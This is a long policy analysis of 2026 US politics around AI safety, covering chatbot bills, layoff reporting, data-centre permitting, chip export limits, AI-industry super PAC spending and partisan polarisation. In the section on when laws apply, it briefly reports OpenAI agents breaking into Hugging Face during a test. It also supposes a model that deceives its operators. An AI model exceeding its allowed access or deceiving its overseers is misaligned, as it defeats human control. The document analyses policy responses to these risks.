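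The November 2026 elections will probably help the template spread. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states and now hold 30 governorships. These states can pass frontier laws without Republican votes, so new laws there would protect more people without necessarily broadening the coalition. Utah's coming session will be a better test of the coalition, because Republican leaders there will have to decide whether to allow a vote on Fiefia's bill if the White House objects again.

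## Do children, jobs, data centres and China help or crowd out extinction risk?

Worries about children, jobs, electricity bills and China have swayed more votes in Congress than fear of extinction has. But most of the resulting measures would do little to keep AI under human control, and one that Trump signed in December 2026 will probably speed up AI development. AI-safety advocates therefore disagree about how much to work with people who have these other worries.

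How much a law helps with extinction risk depends a lot on the stage at which it applies. Some laws would slow the development of frontier AI or let outsiders inspect it, as the federal frontier-safety bills would. Others restrict only what companies and their customers may do with a finished product. A company can lose control of a model before selling it, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A ban on selling certain chatbots would not have applied to those agents, but an outside inspector might have noticed that they were poorly isolated.

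| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it acts on | Likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (chatbots and minors) | Unanimous committee vote, not law | Use | Almost none |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced | Reporting of layoffs | Slight, as a warning sign |
| Local ballot measures on data centres | More than 40 passed | Construction | A small delay, unless they spread widely |
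| Federal permitting law | Signed 3 December | Construction and electricity costs | Probably harmful, because it adds computing power |
| Chip export limits | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet passed | Chinese development | Uncertain |

### Chatbots and children

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor qualified professionals, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves.

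The bill has broader support than most AI bills, but it is still not law. The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, which also dealt with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Congress enacted none of its 2026 bills on minors online, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online*. A frontier-safety rule attached to one of them would be stuck too.

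The GUARD Act would do little to prevent loss of control. A developer could obey every clause and still train a model that deceives its operators. The bill might help indirectly by giving companies a stronger reason to learn how to make models follow rules, which they would also need to do with more powerful systems. But they could probably comply by checking users' ages and filtering the chatbot's output, without learning anything about why the model behaves as it does.

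### Jobs

Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the figures. Two House Democrats and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, introduced their own version in July 2026. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* lists the act among several proposals for protecting workers but mentions no vote on it.

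The existing figures come from what employers choose to say. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Some of these employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may have had reasons not to mention it. A legal duty to report would not remove that problem, but every large company would at least have to answer the same question.

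Left and right seem more willing to work together on counting lost jobs than to agree on who should pay for them. CBS News describes two bills to tax the AI industry, and all the sponsors it names are Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly's bill includes a 50 percent tax on excess profits, and the revenue could be used to retrain workers. The other, from Greg Casar and two colleagues, would tax AI companies on the tokens (small units of text) that their models process, and would raise the rate if unemployment rose.

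A public count of layoffs could show Congress how fast AI was taking over human work. It would be most useful for extinction risk if it revealed that AI companies were replacing their own researchers, the first step in the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. But a company could hand most of its research to AI without laying anyone off, and it would then have nothing to report. A token tax would affect development more directly by making AI more expensive to run, but it would tax a harmless customer-service system as heavily as a dangerous one.

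### Data centres

In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These are the only measures discussed here that voters passed directly. They could in principle slow AI development, because training frontier models takes vast amounts of computing power. But a company that cannot build in one county can usually look for another, so the restrictions would have to cover most of the places with enough land and electricity to delay the most capable models by much. They also don't distinguish between data centres used to train frontier models and those used to run ordinary software.

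Congress meanwhile made data centres easier to build. The Senate advanced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill, by 73 to 25 on 9 November and passed it by 62 to 33 ten days later. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, and Hawley and Mike Rounds were the only Republicans against (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Trump signed it two days later.

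The law speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and solar farms, and makes large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Its supporters describe it in nearly opposite ways. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write it, called it a "bipartisan whack against an industry run amok", as quoted in WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*. The White House said it would help build more data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

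Both descriptions can be true, since a company can pay the full cost of its electricity and still get its data centre sooner. The office of Martin Heinrich, another Democratic author, cited an estimate that data centres could pay about 35 billion dollars more towards transmission over ten years than under existing policy, or 3.5 billion a year across the industry, Edwards reports. Trump's officials expect the law to unlock 1.5 trillion dollars of energy investment. Blum calls power the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running, so a law that eases it will probably give frontier developers more computing power.

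More computing power raises the chance of losing control of AI if it produces more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. The law does not provide for inspecting those systems. A supporter could answer that American officials can inspect data centres more easily in Ohio than in the Persian Gulf, but Congress would still have to pass a law requiring inspections.

The law could also leave some communities with fewer ways to stop projects they oppose, the Associated Press notes. The version the Senate took up gave opponents 150 days after a project's approval to sue on environmental grounds and barred courts from cancelling a permit even if they found a violation, according to Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*. Democrats who voted no argued that the party should have waited for its new majorities and negotiated a better deal, CBS News'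 *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports.

### Chips for China

The export limits target frontier AI development, but only in China and a few other countries. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Because the defence bill passes every year, the chip limits have a far better chance of becoming law than any of the frontier-safety bills.

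The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier version, which would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor the inventory.

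Support comes from both parties' leaders as well as their outer wings. Elizabeth Warren backs all three bills, and Jim Banks, a conservative Republican from Indiana, champions the AI OVERWATCH Act. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both favoured adding chip limits to the defence bill. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure by Banks.

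With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers would probably reach dangerous capabilities later, and American companies would have a weaker excuse for racing. But none of the three bills would make those companies slow down. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips China doesn't get will go to other customers, including American laboratories. Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. A bigger American lead reduces the risk only if somebody uses the extra time for safety work.

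The tracking requirement may prove more useful for controlling AI than the sales ban. To check whether everyone was keeping to a pause, governments would first need to know where the chips were. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but in the week of Huang's Senate hearing Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to adopt software that can track them, according to Eastland. The bill would cover only chips sent abroad, so governments could not use it to verify a pause inside the United States.

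Chinese companies can also use advanced chips by renting computing power in other countries. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required a licence to send such chips to data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). To enforce that rule, officials have to find out who is using large amounts of computing power. To supervise dangerous training runs at home, the government would need much the same information about American companies.

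### The argument over a broader movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the case for joining forces with people who have other concerns about AI. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, says advocates have to take "side roads" to reach their destination. A parent who comes to a meeting about chatbots might stay for a talk about loss of control.

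Alex McCoy leads work with the left at Humans First, the group behind the May letter to Trump. He argues that safety advocates need allies who can bring voters, because the industry will always have more money and influence than AI safety has as a cause on its own. Congress will eventually legislate on AI, and he expects the organised groups that turn up to decide what the law contains.

McCoy also believes that the causes share a root. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of billionaire investors and executives answering to nobody. That may be a good way to recruit people, but it leaves out the part of the extinction argument that applies to public laboratories too, since one that answered to voters could also build a system it was unable to control.

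Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that AI safety will become an "omnicause" that addresses everyone's complaints and loses its focus on extinction. He thinks the demands that rally a crowd often make poor policy. He also thinks safety advocates' best assets are their expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

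The permitting law gives some support to Leicht's worry. Voters were angry about data centres, and Congress responded with a rule on electricity costs and faster construction. In Utah, Republican leaders let Fiefia's bill on companion chatbots go ahead but shelved his frontier-safety bill. A legislature under pressure to do something about AI can pick the easier subject. But neither case proves that the popular cause crowded out frontier safety. Senate talks on a frontier bill had stalled before the permitting vote, and the White House had objected to Fiefia's frontier bill.

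New causes also bring opponents. Civil-liberties and privacy groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Some of them might accept safety tests for frontier models but would hesitate if the same bill made chatbot users prove their age. The causes can also conflict with each other. Labour unions supported the permitting law, while many environmental groups opposed it. A movement that promised construction workers jobs and also promised to stop data centres would have to disappoint either the workers or the data centres' opponents.

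Opponents of bundling also worry that it damages credibility. If a campaigner says AI could kill everyone and then presents a long list of other demands, a sceptic may conclude that the warning is a way to sell the list. Opponents think climate campaigners made this mistake. The concern is strongest for causes unrelated to AI, such as housing policy, and weaker for children's use of chatbots, which at least involves the same companies.

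The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about AI's immediate harms, in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination and lost jobs. The experiments didn't test Leicht's opposite worry, that people who organise around immediate harms will forget about extinction.

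### What moved British adults to act

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest and social movements, published a randomised trial on which AI harms make people willing to act. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. They preregistered the trial, committing to a plan before collecting the data, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

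Harm to the environment scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were ready to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the study, which suggests that the stated willingness to act was sincere.

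The result fits what happened in November, when American voters restricted dozens of data centres near their homes. But Annenberg found a much wider gap between Democrats and Republicans on environmental damage, the harm that moved British adults most, than on children's safety. A campaign about the environment might therefore mobilise many Democrats but lose the Republicans a left-right coalition needs. Republicans do object to data centres near their homes, so an American version of the trial would have to separate local complaints, such as noise and higher bills, from environmental ones.

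The trial, a single session of reading, also couldn't show whether people who join because of a data centre later support rules on loss of control. Sherman's bundling approach works only if they do. To find out, researchers would have to follow recruits for months and ask them to do something about frontier AI, such as calling a senator about safety testing.

### Narrow bills and broad ones

Parents, unions and AI-safety groups could campaign together but ask Congress for separate laws. Legislators face the choice of whether to combine these subjects more directly, because adding a subject to a bill changes who will vote for it.

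The first draft of what became the FRONTIER Act combined safety rules with a requirement that companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. That requirement resembles the Hawley-Warner bill and might have attracted members of Congress who cared more about jobs than about catastrophe. But its drafters split the bill up because it fell under so many committees, each with a chair who could have stopped it.

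Adding other causes to a safety bill can gain or lose votes. Suppose 57 senators would support a narrow bill, three short of the 60 needed to end debate. Adding rules on chatbots wins six more senators and loses two who worry about privacy, so the bill now has 61. If the sponsors then add limits on data centres, which most voters like, they might win another four senators but lose six whose states want the centres built, leaving the bill with 59 votes, too few to pass.

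Brad Carson heads Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First Action, a pro-regulation group that Anthropic backs. He told Hindustan Times that supporters of federal rules may have to compromise on two questions to win votes from both parties. One is whether a bill should cover only existential risks, which for him include AI that helps create biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. The other is how easily the government could shut down a model that goes wrong.

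Sponsors could offer Republicans a bill limited to catastrophic risk in return for a strong power to stop a model, or keep the chatbot rules and accept a weaker power. Someone whose main fear is extinction should prefer the first deal, because an emergency order might stop a runaway system, which chatbot rules cannot do. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot could reasonably prefer the second. Anthropic also has a stake in this choice, since its own draft bill would make officials ask a judge before halting a model.

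## What did campaign money and the 2026 elections change?

People who build AI or invest in it paid for two rival political networks in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, helped defeat the candidate who wrote New York's frontier-AI law, but the candidate it spent most to support lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Public First, which wants stricter rules, helped elect Democrats who had written state AI laws, but it had less success with Republican candidates. Neither network's spending showed whether supporting AI safety hurts a Republican politically, because Leading the Future spent nothing against Republicans running for Congress and the Republican senators who matter most to a safety bill were not up for election.

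### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and took in $50.3 million by the end of that year, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks industry money in elections, lists another $25 million from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz in February 2026.

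The network wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. In October it began running advertisements through a third committee, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in 2025, far more than its filing shows. NOTUS (2026) reports that the larger figure includes money raised by affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The nonprofits don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't check the difference.

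Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier developers and limits on chip exports, and opposes federal preemption of state laws, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter summarising an Intercept analysis. It has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values.

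Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Scripps News (2026) reports that the nonprofit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, so the company may have given more since. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs, and five employees gave another $2.15 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

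The condition on Anthropic's gift may make little difference. If the company's money pays for staff and issue advertisements, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections. Most of those donors are anonymous. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had received about $15.4 million of its $20.7 million directly from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the Republican arm got nearly all its money from the nonprofit.

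Leading the Future faces a different complaint about secrecy. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center accuses Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide whom they pay.

Federal filings show what each committee spent to support or oppose candidates for Congress. The figures below, including those from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and *Building the Future* (2026), run to late November for American Mission and to 1 December for the other committees.

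| Committee | Network | Whom it supports | Spending on candidates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democrats | $18.8 million | Transformer |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republicans | $16.3 million | Citation Needed |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | Candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million | Transformer |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | Democrats | $18.5 million | Transformer |
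| Defending Our Values | Public First | Republicans | $7.9 million | Transformer |

By this measure, Leading the Future outspent Public First by about $38 million to $26 million. NDTV Profit gives much higher totals, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by its own count, more than $63 million for Public First. Part of the difference is that the table leaves out money such as spending on state elections and transfers to other committees. Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

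A third group, Guardrails Alliance, is more clearly on the left. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), two Democratic operatives formed it in June to oppose Leading the Future, with money from donors including union members and AI-safety researchers. It spent against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and both lost. UA.News reports that it spent more than $1 million on the two races combined, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports more than $1 million on each.

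### The model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raises a very large sum early, punishes a few opponents of the industry and rewards friends in both parties. Other legislators see what happened to those opponents and avoid opposing the industry themselves.

Some of the advertisements don't mention the AI industry. ArcaMax (2026) reports that one for Celeste Maloy quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for an Oregon Democrat praised her for standing up to drug companies. Public First's arm paid for the first and Leading the Future's arm paid for the second, so both networks have run advertisements of this kind.

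This method works best on subjects that few voters care about. Suppose a senator expects to lose three points if an industry runs attack advertisements against him. He is better off siding with the industry if he would lose only one point by doing so, but better off resisting if voters care enough that he would lose five. If he resists, he can also attack his opponent for taking the industry's money.

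Data centres made AI much more prominent with voters than cryptocurrency had been. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future still had some success there, spending more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, who won, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

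But a legislator can restrict data centres while quietly giving the industry what it wants on frontier safety, so the Fairshake method may still work on the rules that matter most for extinction risk.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him. Some articles give $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, which matches an earlier count of the filings.

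Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent to Micah Lasher's 39.1 percent, HR NEWS reports. Leading the Future could claim a victory, although AI money overall favoured Bores by nearly two to one. Lasher had other advantages, including the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. Any of these could have decided a four-point race.

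Some observers thought the attacks had even helped Bores, because he could campaign as the man the AI industry feared. After losing, he said the spending had drawn attention to AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who favour AI-safety rules were "far from silenced" after that day's primaries.

Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the super PAC's named donors, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

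The primary is weak evidence about a left-right coalition, though, because its voters were Manhattan Democrats. A Republican in Texas or Utah faces a very different electorate.

### A Republican race about AI

The race for governor of Florida was closer to such a test. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman. Public First also ran advertisements for him that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Arizona Capitol Times. Donalds announced a federal bill to regulate data centres and signalled support for Ron DeSantis's AI bill of rights, which had failed to pass that year. He eventually supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, and won in November.

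Donalds shows that a Republican can favour state regulation of AI and still win a large state. Leading the Future had spent its money without getting him to agree to preemption. But his positions concern states' powers and data centres, and they don't show what he thinks about losing control of AI.

### What the win rates hide

In November, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress (59 percent) won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 of 48 (85 percent). News organisations had not yet called two of its races, including the Mississippi Senate contest, when NDTV Profit published those figures. If it won both, its rate would rise to 90 percent.

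A group can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 won. A group could expect about the same result without changing any votes if it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each had a 40 percent chance.

Many of the network's candidates were in safe seats. By late October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, but only 31 percent of that went to competitive races, mainly the Senate contest in South Carolina. Some of its primary wins were not close either. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that two of the network's Texas candidates avoided run-offs by winning more than half the vote in their primaries.

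A win rate also gives every candidate the same weight. Bores was one of Public First's 17 candidates, but his race accounted for 57 percent of the money that its Democratic and Republican arms spent on congressional races. Leading the Future's campaign against him doesn't count towards its 41 wins, because the group wasn't supporting anyone in that race.

Not all the winners agree with their donors. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who gained most from Leading the Future, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. The money may still get the group's lobbyists a meeting with him, which would be useful to a group that wants to stop or weaken bills.

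Public First's winners include two people who worked on state AI laws. Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was an author of Colorado's original AI Act. The network also helped Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, defeat a progressive challenger. The left wing of a left-right coalition may not welcome the network's help in defeating a progressive.

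### The Senate race in South Carolina

Leading the Future's largest bet on a candidate was Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Published figures for the network's spending on Graham differ, but most of them can be reconciled:

- Daily Caller News Foundation's figure of more than $2 million covers only American Mission.
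- The $4.8 million in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, covers both American Mission and Building the Future.
- Citation Needed's later total for the same two committees is $5.2 million. Building the Future spent $2.5 million of that, which leaves about $2.7 million from American Mission.
- NDTV Profit's "more than $4.1 million" is probably an earlier or incomplete count.

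Late filings may explain the remaining $0.4 million gap between the second and third figures, or the larger figure may include money that American Mission spent on Lindsey Graham earlier in the campaign. Citation Needed put that spending at $374,286 in October.

Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Graham might have lost whatever her position on data centers, because Democrats won in many places that had seemed safe for Republicans. Andrews campaigned on issues including children's online safety and phone-free schools, so even voters who liked her technology policies were not necessarily voting on frontier AI.

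The Democratic wave makes the other races hard to interpret as well. Flint and Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, both Republicans supported by Leading the Future, lost to Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent almost $1.6 million to help the Republican Scott Singer win his primary, partly by attacking a rival. Singer then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute lost, so their party probably mattered more than their views on AI.

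### The Republicans who remain

The Republican senators who have worked most on AI safety were not on the ballot in 2026. Hawley and Cruz won new terms in 2024, and Thune's term runs until January 2029. All three keep their seats, but under a Democratic majority Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer decide what reaches the Senate floor. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, who opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, were not up for election either.

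Some other critics of AI on the right have left office or soon will. Marjorie Taylor Greene resigned from the House in January 2026. Chip Roy, who spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, gave up his House seat to run for attorney general of Texas. DeSantis leaves in January 2027 because of term limits, though Donalds may continue some of his AI policies.

In July, Public First announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI safeguards. Defending Our Values reported supporting only three sitting members, Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and Pete Ricketts, with about $2.1 million in all. The network may have spent some of the rest on issue advertisements, which don't count as spending for a candidate. The public record doesn't show that a large group of Republicans won their seats because of Public First.

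Republicans could also get support from both networks. According to Fox News (2026), Leading the Future supported Hern too, along with Jay Obernolte, the Republican author of the FRONTIER Act. The industry may support the sponsor of a federal safety bill if the bill also overrides state laws.

Leading the Future reported spending $8.2 million against a Democrat and nothing against Republicans. It may have seen no Republican as enough of a threat, or it may have wanted to avoid a fight with the party that controlled Washington. Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat to the Democrat Rutinel. Republicans have therefore seen that a safety group will sometimes help a Democrat defeat them, but they still don't know whether the industry would punish them for supporting strict rules.

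Republicans were also reminded of Trump's power in primaries when Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, whom he opposed, came third in his. Citation Needed's *Elections* records that Republicans from competitive districts, such as Mike Lawler of New York, lost in November. The remaining Republicans are therefore more likely to hold safe seats, where a primary challenger is a greater danger than a Democrat. This may hurt a bipartisan coalition near the centre more than a left-right one, because populists on the right tend to hold safe seats. But Trump can also threaten members in safe seats most easily.

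### Do AI companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Bannon's charge that AI companies were using the crisis to build a cartel fits an old idea in economics. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described regulation as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on that day was wrong. Bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans, and the bootleggers could pay for the politicians' campaigns.

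The two groups don't need to conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere. Yandle's idea is most useful for predicting what form a law will take. Bootleggers want a ban on legal Sunday liquor sales, but would gain nothing from a tax they also had to pay. One can therefore judge whether an AI company is behaving like a bootlegger by which rules it supports.

When the charge is aimed at Anthropic, safety advocates are the Baptists and the company is the bootlegger. Citation Needed notes that some critics believe Anthropic promotes policies that would help its business. Such policies could help through compliance costs, which can take a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. If rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4 percent of it, while one with $20 billion would pay 0.1 percent.

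The usual reply is that the thresholds in California's law and the FRONTIER Act exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would have to do almost nothing to comply. The rules could still hurt a company that had just crossed a threshold, since it would face nearly the same costs as much larger rivals. But this is a much weaker barrier than requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model.

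The companies' lobbying records don't follow a simple pattern. Anthropic backed California's law, which it has to obey, but its draft federal bill would override that law and is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Asking for weaker rules is more consistent with wanting a reputation for safety at a bearable cost than with trying to crush rivals through regulation.

Chip exports are a better example for the critics. Public First campaigns to limit them, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors at little direct cost to the company. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also accept a national-security argument for the limits. Public First opposes preemption, though, while the draft bill from Anthropic, its main known donor, includes it, so the company doesn't seem to dictate all of the group's positions.

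In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate he favoured an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he warned senators against requiring government approval before models are released. OpenAI supported the Illinois law in 2026, while its president, Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a network that opposes strict state rules. Even if OpenAI once wanted licensing to keep rivals out, it had stopped asking for licensing by the time Congress was considering serious bills.

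Leading the Future's donors have an equally clear interest, since light rules would save their companies money and preemption would free them from state laws. Their sincere allies, the Baptists in this case, are free-market Republicans who believe that regulation does more harm than good. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that the network was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. On that account, each side's spending prompted the other to spend more.

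Whatever the companies' motives, their money is awkward for the coalition because Public First depends heavily on one of the companies that right-wing populists distrust. Republicans who accept the group's help give Bannon's audience a reason to doubt them, even if the rules they support would exempt every small developer.

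## Will AI risk become a party issue, as climate change did?

AI risk has started to become a party issue, but Republicans are still divided on it. In September 2026 Trump told his supporters that fear of AI was a Democratic hoax like climate change, while Democratic leaders called for urgent action. Some Republicans contradicted him, and his officials have since told AI companies to hire outside auditors. Republicans were similarly divided on climate change before dissent within the party became rare.

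### How an issue turns partisan

Few voters have time to study a technical subject, so they look for shortcuts. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how people form opinions on hard-to-follow subjects like climate science by using cues, which are signals from their own party and preferred media. A cue can be as simple as a headline saying that the president thinks something is a hoax.

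An issue usually starts to become partisan when party leaders take opposing positions. Journalists report the disagreement, and people who pay little attention to politics learn their party's position, which many then adopt. Once most of a party's voters agree, politicians who dissent risk losing a primary, so they go quiet or leave office, which makes the party's message even clearer.

Small shifts in opinion can add up quickly. Suppose 60 percent of each party's voters are worried about AI. Each round of news reaches half of all voters, and a fifth of the people it reaches adopt their party's view, so some worried Republicans stop worrying and some unworried Democrats start. After one round, 54 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats are worried. After five, the figures are about 35 and 76 percent, a gap of 41 points, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

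### What happened with climate change

Before the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, Gallup found a 14-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change in 2000. By 2017 the gap was 49 points.

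A common explanation is that industry-funded think tanks spread doubt and that journalists gave the doubters equal time. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested the effect of politicians instead. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They used software to measure possible causes in news coverage, including messages from each party's politicians, and compared how coverage and opinion changed over time.

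Merkley and Stecula found that scepticism about climate change among Republicans was associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. In their Breakthrough Institute essay about the research, they say that Democratic messages tended to come before Republican scepticism. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and at least 90 percent of their messages supported the science or called for action. Republicans appeared in fewer than 10 percent of stories by the end of the period studied. While George W. Bush was president, under 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. During Barack Obama's second term, over 40 percent rejected either the science or policies to limit warming.

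Republican voters often heard about climate change from politicians they disliked. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released a documentary about it in 2006, when 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him. The next year he featured in more than half of Fox News Channel's climate stories.

To test for cause and not just correlation, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views. This supports the idea that the other party's leaders can push people away from a position by endorsing it. However, the participants were paid volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and reading one message differs from hearing it for years.

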